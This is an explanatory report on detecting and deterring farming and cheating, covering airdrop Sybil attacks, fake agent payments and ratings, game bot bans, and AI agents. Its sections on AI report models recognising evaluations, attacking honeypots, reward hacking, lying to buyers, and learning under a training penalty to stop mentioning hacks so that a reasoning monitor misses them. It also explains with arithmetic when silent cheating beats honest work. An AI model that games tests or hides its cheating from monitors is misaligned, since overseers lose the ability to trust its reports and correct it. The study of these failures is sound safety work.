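Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, examined Astra before its release. According to OpenAI's system card, in 41.1% of samples Astra's reasoning contained a mention of being evaluated, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning setting. The share was 50.6% at Astra's highest setting. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment, partly because it had only three days for testing.

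Models that suspect they are being tested don't always behave better. In the ExploitGym honeypot test, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reasoned about how OpenAI had constructed the honeypot, yet it attacked the planted systems in more than half of its runs. Astra mostly reasoned about whether OpenAI had made the task impossible on purpose. In AISI's tests, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. It is unclear how much this influenced its attacks.

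An agent's belief that it is in a test does not reliably excuse an attack. The agent may attack because it expects no harm, which would make the attack weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other companies wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before exceeding their permitted limits.

OpenAI tried to separate good behaviour from suspicion of being tested by replaying 54,218 of its staff's coding tasks with both models, Astra and Sol. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the tasks and Sol's in 2.8%. Among the tasks where neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol. Written suspicion therefore can't explain most of the improvement. OpenAI can't rule out unwritten suspicion in the same way, and it found that Astra had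 more control over what its reasoning revealed.

If agents learn to recognise bait, a honeypot remains useful for judging the agents that touch it but becomes less useful for estimating how many cheat. If half the cheats that would have touched the honeypot in the table now avoided it, it would flag 15% of cheats instead of 30%. A flag would still be correct 99.7% of the time. But the operator would see 300 cheats instead of 600, and would conclude that cheating had halved if it didn't know that agents had learned to avoid the honeypot.

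The same problem affects low scores on tests of newer models. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports results from the safety company Gray Swan, which gave agents 25 scenarios where they could fool the scorer or overstep their task. GPT-6.2 Astra did so in 0.8% of runs and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Gemini's high rate is hard to dismiss, but GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate is more ambiguous because, according to OpenAI's own system card, this model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*).

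## Do the methods work where agents earn points or tokens in open markets?

The methods partly work. Where payments are public, anyone can trace money between accounts as a game operator does, and this exposes large groups that take few precautions. But a farmer who loses an account can open another for almost nothing, and nobody sees all of one owner's activity.

A game company owns the accounts, the logs and the currency, so it can compare internet addresses, take back gold and close accounts. Nobody has that control over a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers keep jointly. Anyone can create a wallet, the equivalent of an account, without giving a name. The ledger shows every transfer between wallets but not who owns the wallets, and an owner can spread activity over several blockchains. Tokens, the currencies on these ledgers, sell openly for ordinary money, so a farmer doesn't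 need a black market.

### Farming an airdrop

The best-documented farming of this kind targets airdrops, in which a project gives new tokens to people who have used its service. The project scores each wallet's activity before a chosen date and uses the score to set that wallet's share. Someone who expects an airdrop can therefore earn more by repeating a little activity in a hundred wallets. Computer scientists call this use of many identities by one person a Sybil attack.

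Investigators link wallets by their funding, timing and actions. Here are five invented wallets that all qualify for an airdrop:

| Wallet | First money from | Actions | Last money to |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Wallet H, 10:00 | Deposit, swap, lend | Wallet K |
| B | Wallet H, 10:02 | Deposit, swap, lend | Wallet K |
| C | Wallet H, 10:04 | Deposit, swap, lend | Wallet K |
| D | Exchange, 10:05 | Deposit, swap, lend | Wallet K |
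| E | Exchange, 18:30 | Swap, buy artwork | None sent |

A, B and C share a funder. D got its money from an exchange, a company where customers buy and sell tokens, so only its timing, actions and final transfer connect it to the others. E belongs to a stranger who uses the same exchange. An investigator who treated the exchange as an ordinary funder would link E and thousands of other customers to the group. But if the investigator ignores exchanges and D's owner also cashes out through one, no transfer connects D to the group.

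### How Arbitrum filtered its airdrop

Arbitrum, a network that handles transactions for the Ethereum blockchain, announced an airdrop in 2023. The analytics company Nansen helped design the rules. A wallet earned points, for example, for moving funds to the network, making more than ten transactions, or being active in at least two different months, and it lost points for behaviour typical of farmers. Wallets with at least three points qualified, and those with more points received more tokens. Nansen set the activity threshold at two months because the median wallet had been active in only one. More than 1 million wallets had done all their trading within two days, according to The Block.

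Researchers at Offchain Labs, which worked on the airdrop with Nansen, then looked for Sybils. The project's notes, *sybil detection*, describe the method:

1. Remove exchanges, bridges (services that move tokens between blockchains) and other addresses that many people share.
2. Draw one graph of all transfers of money, and another of only the first transfer into each wallet and the last transfer out of it.
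3. Split the graphs into connected groups, and divide the large groups further.
4. Flag groups that fit known patterns, such as money moving within a group of more than 20 wallets, a common source of funds, or similar activity.

A person also checked the results for false positives. Of about 2.3 million wallets that had moved funds to Arbitrum, 625,143 ended up on the list. The project had removed about 135,000 as Sybils and about 37,000 because they belonged to exchanges and other services.

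Nansen says the project excluded the Sybils, while the Arbitrum Foundation says it merged each group into a single recipient. An honest person with several wallets would get nothing if the wallets were excluded, but one share if they were merged.

The filter seems to have missed many Sybil addresses. *Arbitrum airdrop marred by Sybil attacks*, from crypto.news, reports that the security research group X-explore found another 148,595 among the recipients. X-explore estimated that Sybil groups received 253 million tokens, or 21.8% of the airdrop. If both sets of figures are right, Arbitrum caught just under half of the Sybil addresses. But X-explore also had to infer who owned the addresses, so its count isn't a reliable benchmark either.

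Its explanation is convincing, though. According to X-explore, farmers moved money through exchanges and bridges to break the links between their wallets, and Arbitrum had removed exchange and bridge addresses from its graphs. Over five days in August 2022, 2,997 of the later recipients withdrew funds from the exchange Binance. Some were probably unrelated customers, but the ledger can't show which.

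### Confessions and bounties at LayerZero

LayerZero, a service that connects blockchains, tried to get farmers to identify themselves. Almost 6 million wallets had used it by May 2024, when *Addressing Sybil Activity* (Mitch, 2024) announced the terms. Farmers who reported their own wallets within 14 days would keep 15% of their tokens, "no questions asked". Anyone LayerZero caught after that would get nothing. The public could then report the remaining farmers and receive 10% of the tokens those farmers would have had.

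A farmer who confesses keeps 15% of the tokens, while one who hides keeps all of them if nobody finds the wallet. If *p* is the chance of getting caught, hiding yields (1 − *p*) of the tokens on average, so confessing is better only if *p* is above 85%. A farmer could also report only the wallets that shared an obvious funder and stay quiet about the rest.

Users had reported about 100,000 of their own addresses by 13 May, four days before the deadline, according to ForkLog. That is a useful number of cases to collect with a web form, but small beside the 803,093 addresses that crypto.news reported were on LayerZero's own list. It is also an unreliable count of farmers, because LayerZero's definition covered anyone who had used certain popular apps, and LayerZero added that people who thought they were Sybils probably were. An honest user who feared being wrongly flagged had the same reason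 to take the 15% as a farmer did. The five EVE Online players who reported their own exploit had a better offer, since they kept their accounts and got back what they had put in.

LayerZero first flagged over 2 million addresses, then tightened its criteria to spare legitimate users. The Defiant reported that LayerZero called the shorter list preliminary and said it might still remove addresses from it.

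The public hunt began on 18 May. Each report had to cover at least 20 addresses and explain its method, according to Coinspeaker's *LayerZero to Begin Reward Distribution for Sybil Bounty Hunters*. So many reports arrived that LayerZero stopped accepting them for a day or two. Its chief executive, Bryan Pellegrino, suggested that people filing reports put down a deposit of about 0.02 ether, Ethereum's currency, according to ForkLog's *LayerZero Labs Halts Public Hunt for Sybil Attackers*.

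Without a deposit, an accuser who is wrong loses only the time spent writing the report, so even a report with a 5% chance of success is worth sending. If the accuser loses a deposit *D* when wrong and earns a reward *R* when right, reporting is profitable on average only if the chance of being right exceeds *D* / (*D* + *R*). A deposit as large as the reward would discourage anyone who is less than 50% sure. It is unclear how many of LayerZero's reports accused honest people, so the large number of submissions is only indirect evidence of false accusations.

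LayerZero eventually published a list of successful hunters, so the scheme produced some usable reports. Someone still had to judge them, and a game operator has better records for doing that.

### How the threshold sets the number

A later review for the network Linea shows how much these counts depend on the investigator's choices. Polk's *Linea Airdrop Sybil Detection* reports that Nansen checked 1,297,203 addresses and at first flagged 654,443, just over half. Many people have several wallets for good reasons, so Nansen relaxed its rules to spare small farmers and ordinary users. It then removed 516,960 addresses, or 40% of those checked.

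The change spared 137,483 addresses, although no new evidence about them had emerged. Nansen says it preferred missing farmers to punishing genuine users, and Linea opened a portal for disputes. But the method is secret and Polk gives no error rate, so outsiders can't check whether the balance was right.

All three projects focused on groups of about 20 wallets or more. A farmer with 60 wallets who learns this can split them into four groups of 15 and fund each group from a different exchange account. Linea treated the number as typical rather than fixed, which makes it harder to exploit.

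Lists of removed wallets can also be used as training data. *Detecting Sybil Addresses in Blockchain Airdrops* (2025) tested a model on 193,701 addresses, 23,240 of them labeled Sybil. If such labels come from a project's own filter, they have the same weakness as a game's ban list.

### Payments between AI agents

AI agents now have their own payment systems, and most of the recorded activity on one of them, x402, isn't evidence of trade. With x402, a program can pay for a web request in tokens tied to the dollar. *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (Ling, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) traced 136.7 million x402 payments, worth $44.1 million, over 280 days on the blockchain Base.

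They had to discard most of the usual signs of fake trade. Genuine agents pay automatically, at regular intervals and in tiny fixed amounts. Even a shared funder proves little, because companies that host agents' wallets top them up from one account. Ling and colleagues therefore asked whether the money ever left the group of linked wallets:

| Where the money went | Share of payments | Share of value |
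|---|---|---|
| Back to the same wallet, or around a completely closed group | 21.2% | 54.1% |
| To another wallet in the same linked group | 63.8% | 16.8% |
| Outside any group they could identify | 15.0% | 29.1% |

In one linked group, 337 wallets made 31.6 million payments to a single hub, which returned 98% of the money to the wallet that had funded the group. Ling and colleagues call only the closed loops fictitious. The other internal payments could be a company's bookkeeping for real customers, but they aren't purchases from an independent seller.

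A third party usually pays the network fees on x402, so making many payments costs an agent or seller almost nothing in fees. Fees for all 136.7 million payments totaled about $355,583, or a quarter of a cent each. Rewarding agents or sellers for the number of payments therefore encourages them to inflate it.

Checking whether money leaves the group works for the same reason as a game's money accounts, because a token that one wallet receives must have left another. But the check can't follow money through exchanges, so money can leave a group and return undetected. Ling and colleagues could only say that genuine trade was worth between $187,861, the amount shown to have reached a listed service, and $20.3 million.

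### Buying a reputation

Ratings are even easier to farm than payments. ERC-8004 is a public registry where anyone can list an AI agent and others can rate it. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied it on three blockchains in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* The registry stops owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can still rate them from a new wallet. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the ratings came with no evidence that the reviewer had used the agent.

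If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of maximum ratings needed to lift it to a threshold *τ* is

*k* = *n*(*τ* − *m*) / (maximum − *τ*), rounded up.

An agent with four ratings averaging 80 out of 100 needs four perfect ratings to raise its average to 90. At the typical fee on Base of $0.0027 per rating, those four cost about one cent. The median agent needed only one perfect rating.

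Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets traced back to the same first funder, which were 59% to 91% of all reviewers, depending on the blockchain. On Base, removing their ratings left 87% of rated agents with no ratings. Some of these reviewers may be unrelated customers of a company that funds all its agents' wallets, so the true share of fake reviewers could be lower. But the lack of evidence that reviewers used the agents they rated is a problem even if the reviewers are real.

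Among agents that also had other ratings, the flagged ratings raised the median affected score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. The low ratings on BNB Smart Chain could be attacks on competitors or the output of a harsh automated reviewer.

### What AI agents do in experiments

None of this shows that an AI model decided to farm, because the ledger records wallets, and a person with a simple script leaves the same traces as an agent. Simulations can show what models do, but in most of them the researchers scripted the deceptive behavior themselves.

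Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) had AI agents buy from AI-run restaurants and contractors, some of which advertised fake awards, fake reviews or hidden instructions to the buyer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never fell for these tactics, while hidden instructions often diverted all of GPT-4o's payments. Every model tested strongly preferred the first offer it received and accepted it 60–100% of the time. A seller could therefore farm sales by answering quickly instead of offering something better. The market didn't change over time, so the experiment couldn't show sellers learning to do this.

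*Agent Bazaar* (Karten, Crow and Jin, 2026) tested the effect of easily replaced identities in a used-car market. One dishonest principal controlled several of the 12 sellers and described poor cars as good ones. When the reputation of one of these false identities fell below 0.3, the principal replaced it with a new one, which started at 0.8. Fraud earned under 5% of revenue with three false identities and 10–17% with nine. The AI buyers avoided most of the bad cars, but they also bought less. When the researchers told buyers running on Gemini to compare price, description and reputation, the fraudulent share fell by about 30% in a market with six false identities.

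*Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence, because its AI sellers chose for themselves whether to lie about quality. The sellers lied when only ratings restrained them, and lied less when they could back a claim with a deposit that a cheated buyer could win.

In an example with invented prices, a good product sells for $10 and costs $6 to make, while a bad one costs $2. An honest seller earns $4, and one who sells the bad product as good earns $8. If the cheat forfeits a $9 deposit whenever a buyer challenges the claim, each challenged sale loses $1, so cheating earns more than honest selling only if fewer than 44% of buyers challenge. The agents in the study all ran on GPT-4o, an old model, so the result is weak evidence of what current ones would do.

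Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has reputation points called karma that agents could farm. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) quotes one well-connected agent's profile as "speedrunning Moltbook karma". A person may have written that line, since *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) notes that the site doesn't verify whether a person or a program runs an account. The points also carry little information because agents almost never downvote. *Form Without Function* (2026) reports that 99.1% of posts had no downvotes.

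There is therefore little direct evidence that AI agents farm points in open markets on their own initiative, but much stronger evidence that such markets are easy to farm.

### What has to replace the operator

Some game methods need only a public ledger, while others depend on powers that somebody has to recreate. The table is partly inference, especially for honeypots:

| Game method | Without a central operator | What it needs first |
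|---|---|---|
| Recognising bots by their habits | Can link similar wallets, but automation proves nothing | Other evidence of common ownership |
| Tracing transfers | Works until money enters an exchange | Records shared by exchanges |
| Checking where money comes from and goes | Works for tokens, but not for ratings | Ratings tied to payments |
| Honeypots | Can expose a wallet, but its owner can abandon it | Identity checks or deposits |
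| Banning accounts | Achieves little while new ones are nearly free | Identity checks or deposits |

Identity checks aren't conclusive. The Linea addresses had passed a "Proof of Humanity" check before Nansen removed 40% of them. Either many people had got several wallets through the check, or Nansen's filter wrongly removed many legitimate users. To stop Sybils, a check has to establish that a person hasn't registered before, which is harder than establishing that they are human. Even a check that did this wouldn't show whether the person's agent does good work.

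Deposits work without identifying the participants, but someone has to hold the money and decide whether a claim was false. Judging claims is easy in a simulation that records each product's true quality. Someone judging claims about a research report or a piece of software would face the same difficulties as a monitor that reads an agent's log.

*Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) tries to do without either by making a false reputation expensive. Suppose a buyer already pays a translation service. The method finds the service's other customers and uses their payments to rate sellers the buyer hasn't tried. A dishonest seller can create a thousand wallets that pay it, but they don't raise its rating unless they also pay the translation service, and the seller doesn't get that money back. Ramji and colleagues prove that the seller's rating can't exceed what its wallets have paid to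 services the buyer already uses, because all the trust has to pass through those payments.

The method was tested on x402 payment records. Pushing a fake seller to the top of the list for all 813 test buyers would have cost $8,259, a fifth of what those buyers had spent, compared with $358 under a simple count of shared customers. The method predicted which new seller a buyer would choose about as well as that count did, ranking the right one first about 23% of the time.

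A patient farmer could still become one of the sellers that buyers already trust by first running a cheap, honest service. The proof assumes this doesn't happen. Targeting only the biggest buyer would have cost $291, although that buyer had spent $12,612. New buyers have no payment history, so they get no ratings. The test data are also doubtful. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but Ling and colleagues found that most x402 payments on Base in a partly overlapping period stayed within linked groups. Some of the 813 "buyers" may therefore belong to farmers, and their next purchases would be unusually easy to predict.

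Other proposals would limit the damage instead. *AgentValve* (2026) would cap how much money a group of fake identities can put at risk, however many identities it adds. In *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), Google DeepMind researchers use "permeability" to mean how strongly a market of agents and the human economy affect each other. They argue for setting up safeguards in advance, because agents can make thousands of decisions before a person can react. One such safeguard would be to stop agents from exchanging points for money until someone has checked how they earned the points. A project can still refuse to pay at that stage, but it can't take tokens back from a wallet it doesn't control.

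## What happens after detection, and does it reduce farming?

Enforcement can reduce farming, but the figure operators publish most often is the number of banned accounts, which doesn't measure whether farming has fallen. An operator that has found a farmer can ban the account immediately, wait to include it in a mass ban, or confiscate the gold. It can also make gold harder to sell, or sell gold to players itself. Most of these choices also have drawbacks for honest players.

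### Banning now or later

An immediate ban stops an account from earning, but it also gives the bot's maker quick feedback. A maker who changes one detail of the bot every day, and loses accounts within a day of each detection, can work out which detail gave the bot away. Some operators therefore wait, then ban all the detected accounts on the same day, which players call a ban wave. If the ban comes after a month of daily changes, the maker can't easily tell which version the detector recognised.

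The bots keep earning in the meantime. The hypothetical Lineage bot from earlier earns 50,000 gold an hour, so it would need five days to earn back its 6-million-gold subscription. If the operator banned the bot after two days, its owner would lose 3.6 million. If the operator waited 30 days for the next wave, the owner would be 30 million ahead, and other characters would already hold most of that gold. In a free-to-play game, the owner has no subscription to earn back and profits from any delay.

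Waiting also gives investigators time to trace the gold. In the earlier example of a farming group, a well-timed ban on the seller recovered almost all of the gold, while banning the farmers after delivery recovered almost none. According to EVE Online's *Security Update* (2018), one player's report can lead investigators through a web of transactions to a large ring. Blizzard's trading freeze of October 2026 is a compromise. It stops the gold from leaving while staff investigate, but the owner will notice the freeze.

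Delaying a ban has little value when the accounts have not earned anything yet. EVE Online's *Monthly Ban Report* (2026) describes programs that create hundreds or thousands of accounts within a very short time. The security team permanently suspends the vast majority of these accounts before anyone can log in.

The length of a ban also depends on how easily the player can replace the account. In early 2018, CCP suspended EVE Online players for three days for a first botting offence and banned them permanently for a second, Imperium News reported. By July 2020, CCP was permanently banning free accounts for a first offence, while subscribers generally still got three days, according to a company post in EVE News 24's *Dev Blog* (2020). A three-day suspension may deter a subscriber who runs a bot on the side, but it would hardly deter someone who can open another free account in minutes.

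### Confiscation and legal gold

An operator that bans buyers would lose paying customers, so EVE Online's security team usually takes back the value of what the buyers bought. Buyers who have already spent the money often end up with a negative balance.

Confiscation raises the real price of black-market gold. If a seller charges *P* and the operator takes the gold back with probability *p*, buyers pay an average of *P* / (1 − *p*) for the gold they keep. With a 20% chance of confiscation, gold advertised at $20 effectively costs $25. If the operator sold the same amount legally for $24, a buyer who cared only about price would do better to buy from the operator.

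CCP began offering such a legal route in 2008. A player can buy an item called PLEX for real money and sell it inside the game to another player, who can use it to pay for game time. The ISK passes from one player to the other, so the sale creates no new ISK. PCGamesN describes the effect on gold farmers as dramatic but gives no figures.

In 2016, CCP let people play EVE for free indefinitely, which lowered the farmers' costs again. It also made stolen passwords more useful, because thieves could try login details from other companies' data breaches on old EVE accounts and play for free on any that worked.

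Criminals also learned to exploit PLEX. EVE Online's *Team Security 2021 in Review* describes how they buy it with stolen credit cards and resell it at a discount. A seller who pays nothing for PLEX can undercut any legal price, and the operator may have to refund the card's real owner. Legal sales also don't resolve one of the original complaints, that a rich character may belong to someone who bought the wealth instead of earning it in the game.

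EVE Online's security team has tried to discourage buyers by arguing in *Team Security* that everything sold on outside websites comes from card fraud, hacked accounts or bot farms, "No exception". That is probably too strong, since The Nosy Gamer's *Flying Solo In EVE* (2026) recalls stories of Ukrainian players who sold their in-game possessions to get by during the Russian invasion of 2014 and lost their accounts for it.

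### RuneScape's trade limits

In December 2007, Jagex tried to make black-market gold impossible to deliver. It began blocking any RuneScape trade in which the official values of the two players' offers differed by too much, at first about 3,000 coins. It also ended open combat in the Wilderness, a region where players could kill one another for their possessions, because a seller could have delivered gold there by losing a fight on purpose.

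The limit did not depend on detecting anyone, so bot makers had no detector to study. At 3,000 coins a trade, a customer who bought 5 million coins would have needed 1,667 trades to collect them. But Heeks recorded a black-market price for RuneScape gold in mid-2008, so sellers were still advertising it half a year later. Players could get around the limit by balancing a trade with junk officially valued at more than anyone would pay for it.

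Honest players could no longer give a friend an expensive present or hand their old equipment to a beginner, and those who enjoyed fighting in the Wilderness lost that part of the game. Restricting gifts can affect many people, since almost a tenth of the characters in the Aion data took part in a one-way payment within a month.

Players kept asking for free trade, and Jagex held a vote on it that ended in January 2011. More than a million people voted, and about nine in ten wanted free trade back. Jagex restored it, along with the old Wilderness, that February. The vote shows that the limits were unpopular, but not how well they worked, and gold sellers had as much reason as anyone to vote for free trade. Jagex has since relied on finding and banning bots, and was still banning them by the million in 2026.

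### What the ban counts contain

EVE Online has published ban counts on and off for years. The Nosy Gamer's *CCP's War On Bots And Illicit RMT* (2018) and EVE Online's *Monthly Security Report* (2019) give these figures:

| Type of offence | February to mid-July 2018 | September 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Botting | 4,250 | 2,822 |
| Real-money trading | 8,771 | 1,706 |
| Account hacking | 5,377 | 732 |

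MMOHuts' *EVE Online posts February ban numbers* reports that the company permanently banned over 4,000 accounts in February 2026. The June 2026 report sorts offences into automated account creation, botting and other forbidden automation, selling, buying, hacking or disputed ownership, and disputed payments. It lists 3,165 bans for automation but notes that not all of those accounts were running bots. When the team catches a player botting on one account, it bans every account that player owns.

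Delta Force, a free-to-play shooter from TiMi Studio Group, reports far more bans. Its security team publishes weekly totals for programs that register accounts in bulk, collect supplies in matches and sell them. Kicevski (2026), in *Delta Force Reports 1,419 10-Year Bans*, and in two later articles, *Delta Force Reports 58,114 Economic-Security Bans for September 7-13* and *Delta Force Issued 151,298 Economic-Security Account Bans*, summarised four weeks of these notices:

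| Week in 2026 | Accounts banned |
|---|---|
| 31 August to 6 September | 116,764 |
| 7 to 13 September | 58,114 |
| 14 to 20 September | 95,096 |
| 21 to 27 September | 151,298 |

The count halved in one week, then more than doubled over the next two. A new season was due to start on 8 September, so bot makers may have stopped to update their programs, or the update may have disrupted the detectors. Or the farming may have hardly changed, and the security team may have processed more cases in some weeks than in others. The team also confiscated gains in 76,081 cases in the last of these weeks, up from 30,953 in the first.

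A ban count is roughly the number of farming accounts multiplied by the share the operator catches. An operator that catches 10% of 10,000 bots bans 1,000. If the number of bots falls to 2,000 and the operator catches half, it still bans 1,000. The count also rises if farmers respond to bans by opening more accounts, so a high count can mean that accounts are too cheap.

In EVE Online, bans seem to have risen while botting fell. EVE Online (2020) reported in March 2020 that the number of suspected botters and the wealth they produced had both fallen by 80% in a year. About halfway through that year, in September 2019, CCP issued 2,822 botting bans, more than three times the monthly average for February to July 2018. A burst of bans could have driven the bots out, which would explain both figures.

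Publishing ban counts still has a purpose. The Ancient Gaming Noob's *Friday Bullet Points on Saturday About EVE Online* (2026) points out that some players will assume the operator does nothing if they can't see it acting. CCP's staff had the same worry in 2018, telling PCGamesN they doubted that bans had any impact and would judge their work by what players thought of it.

But players' opinions are a poor guide to the number of bots. In October 2026, the player who reported the most suspected bots was right about 15% of the time, and another was right in 13 of 1,103 reports. A third player was right 99% of the time. These figures count a report as right only if it led to a ban, so they may understate the players' accuracy. Players had reported fewer than half of the accounts that the company banned for botting that month.

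### Better signs that farming has fallen

The black-market price of gold is a useful measure of whether bans work because it doesn't depend on the operator's detectors. If bans remove a lot of gold from sale, the price should rise. The Nosy Gamer's *A Quick Look At EVE Online Security* (2019) applied this reasoning to July 2019, when bans for real-money trading were 20.4% above the average for the first half of the year. The blogger couldn't tell whether CCP was trying harder or whether more players were selling their wealth before quitting, as many had threatened to do over an unpopular change to the game.

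On one trading website, the number of ISK sellers had fallen and the price of ISK had risen by 10%. Players cashing out should have increased the number of sellers and lowered the price, so both changes fit tougher enforcement better. But the price also rises when more people want to buy, and it falls when inflation makes game money less valuable, so an operator should compare it with the number of active players and with prices inside the game.

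On 14 and 15 July 2018, ISK sales on the same website were about twice that month's daily average, judging by buyers' reviews. By then, CCP had issued more than 18,000 bans since February. The bans had evidently not put the sellers out of business, although two days are too few to show a trend.

The share of new money that bots create measures the damage more directly. CCP's 80% figure is close to this, and the company credited it to targeting the most valuable bots and whole organisations. But CCP could count only the bots it suspected. If some bot makers learned to avoid suspicion, their bots would have dropped out of the figure while still farming.

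An operator can also check how many banned farmers come back. If it bans 1,000 accounts and their owners replace 900 of them within a week, the bans have achieved little. In July 2020, four months after announcing the 80% fall, CCP published a chart showing that attempts to evade bans were increasing, and it made reducing them one of its main aims. It also said that many of the people it banned knew botting broke the rules, so a warning would not have changed their minds.

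The amount confiscated is harder to interpret. EVE's security team removed 3.2 trillion ISK connected with illicit sales in October 2026, or about 0.1% of the ISK that active players held a year earlier. That could be a large or small part of the black market, depending on how much ISK sellers delivered that month, which can't be inferred from the amount confiscated.

### Wrongful bans and uneven penalties

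In early 2020, CCP mistakenly banned some players who used GeForce Now, an Nvidia service that runs games on remote machines and streams the picture to the player. EVE's rules allow players to use the service. CCP did not explain the mistake, but many unrelated players would have been connecting from the same company's addresses, which can look like a bot farm. CCP thought it had corrected all these bans and asked anyone it had missed to contact support.

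The rule that a player loses every account deters people from running a bot on a spare account while keeping their main character safe. It also makes a false flag more harmful, because an honest player with three accounts can lose all three.

CCP says it never bans anyone because of reports alone and that its staff investigate each case. In the first seven months of 2020, players sent 107,000 reports, of which 27,000 led to permanent bans on 4,600 accounts. The other three-quarters led to no permanent ban, and an operator that acted on reports automatically would have punished many honest players.

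An operator can also identify the right person but impose the wrong penalty. In August 2026, a prize-winning EVE streamer held giveaways that broke the rule against making viewers pay to enter. The company traced where the ships came from and where they went, and staff watched all 12 hours of the stream. They concluded that he had "absolutely exchanged spaceships for money" but was not running a black-market business.

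The company's first penalty dealt only with the items. After players protested, a staff member admitted that he had failed to pass on important context to the team that decided the penalty, and the company added a temporary ban, reportedly of seven days. Selling normally brings a permanent ban for a first offence, and The Nosy Gamer suspected favouritism. The staff member explained that intentions matter. That principle is reasonable, but players will find it hard to trust if the company applies it more generously to people it works with.

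### Voiding scores and repairing tasks

Operators of AI agents can void a score, fix the environment where the agent earned it, or retrain the model. Voiding the score corrects the leaderboard, as when Cole and colleagues set the credit from eight exploits to zero. A banned farmer at least has to pay for a new account, but voiding a score leaves the model unchanged, so the next agent that runs on it will be just as likely to cheat.

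Repairing the environment, like RuneScape's trade limit, works without anyone identifying the cheats. It can also get in the way of honest work. For example, removing a project's version history hides the official solution from an agent, but engineers routinely use that history to find out when a bug appeared. An operator that removes it may therefore test a slightly different skill.

A loophole does more damage in training than in a test, because a model that cheats successfully in training becomes more likely to cheat again. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes four "vulnerability games", which are training tasks with deliberate loopholes. In one, harmful and harmless prompts came in different styles, and the models learned to behave safely in test situations but not in real-world ones. The researchers also found such behaviour more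 often in more capable models. Repairing the task afterwards would not undo what a model had already learned.

Operators can also give agents a permitted way to stop when they can't complete a task, much as PLEX gives players a permitted way to buy gold. This option takes little effort to add, and it greatly reduced cheating on ImpossibleBench's contradictory tasks, though more for some models than others.

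### When a penalty teaches silence

Retraining can change a model's inclination to cheat, while a ban can't change that of a bot's maker. But retraining can also teach the model to hide its cheating. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too. The model could reduce the penalty by cheating less or by writing less about it.

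According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), words associated with hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training. But features of its solutions that are associated with reward hacking became 26% more frequent, and the share of its hacks that it did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

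Suppose that the model hacked 100 times at the start and that hacks increased by the same 26% as those features:

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The silent hacks would have quadrupled. Someone who only counted suspicious words would have concluded that the penalty was working very well. Judging enforcement by the number of bans is the same mistake. Google noticed the problem because it also examined the solutions. The suspicious words declined much faster than the mentions of hacks, perhaps because the model described its hacks more briefly or in milder terms.

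In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the process that set the penalty, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model stop mentioning them. But the comparison covers only what the model wrote, so the 26% rise in hack-like solutions could have another cause. The run was also small and did not contribute to any production model, so it doesn't show that Gemini 4 Argon hides its shortcuts.

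A simple calculation shows when a penalty encourages hiding. Suppose that on a hard task honest work earns 0.2 points on average, a cheat earns 1 point, and a detected cheat loses 2. The detector catches 80% of the cheats that the agent writes about and 30% of the silent ones:

- Cheating openly earns 1 − 0.8 × 2 = −0.6 points.
- Cheating silently earns 1 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.4 points.
- Working honestly earns 0.2 points.

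Training favours whatever earns the most, which here is silent cheating. If the penalty were 5 points, silent cheating would earn −0.5 and honest work would earn more. But a larger penalty also makes false flags more harmful, because the model would learn to avoid honest behaviour that the detector might flag. Catching more of the silent cheating is safer than raising the penalty. At a detection rate above 40%, honest work would earn more even with the original penalty.

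Bots adapt to bans in a similar way. If an operator bans only the bots that walk in straight lines, the others will survive and their makers will copy them. But a bot's maker intends to evade the detector, while nobody at Google wanted the model to keep quiet. Training produced the evasion, and the model need not have planned it either. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) proposes a way to measure which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help developers find the cause of such a change.

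Game operators ban bots in waves, delaying each ban so that the bot's maker doesn't learn which behaviour triggered it. Training doesn't allow this delay either, because a penalty there works only by connecting the score to the behaviour, so the model adapts to whatever the detector responds to. Developers can protect a detector only by keeping its results out of training and using them just to measure how often the model cheats. Google follows this principle for its models' written reasoning, which it doesn't penalise. Even a detector kept separate can influence the model if developers repeatedly change the training until the detector raises fewer alarms.
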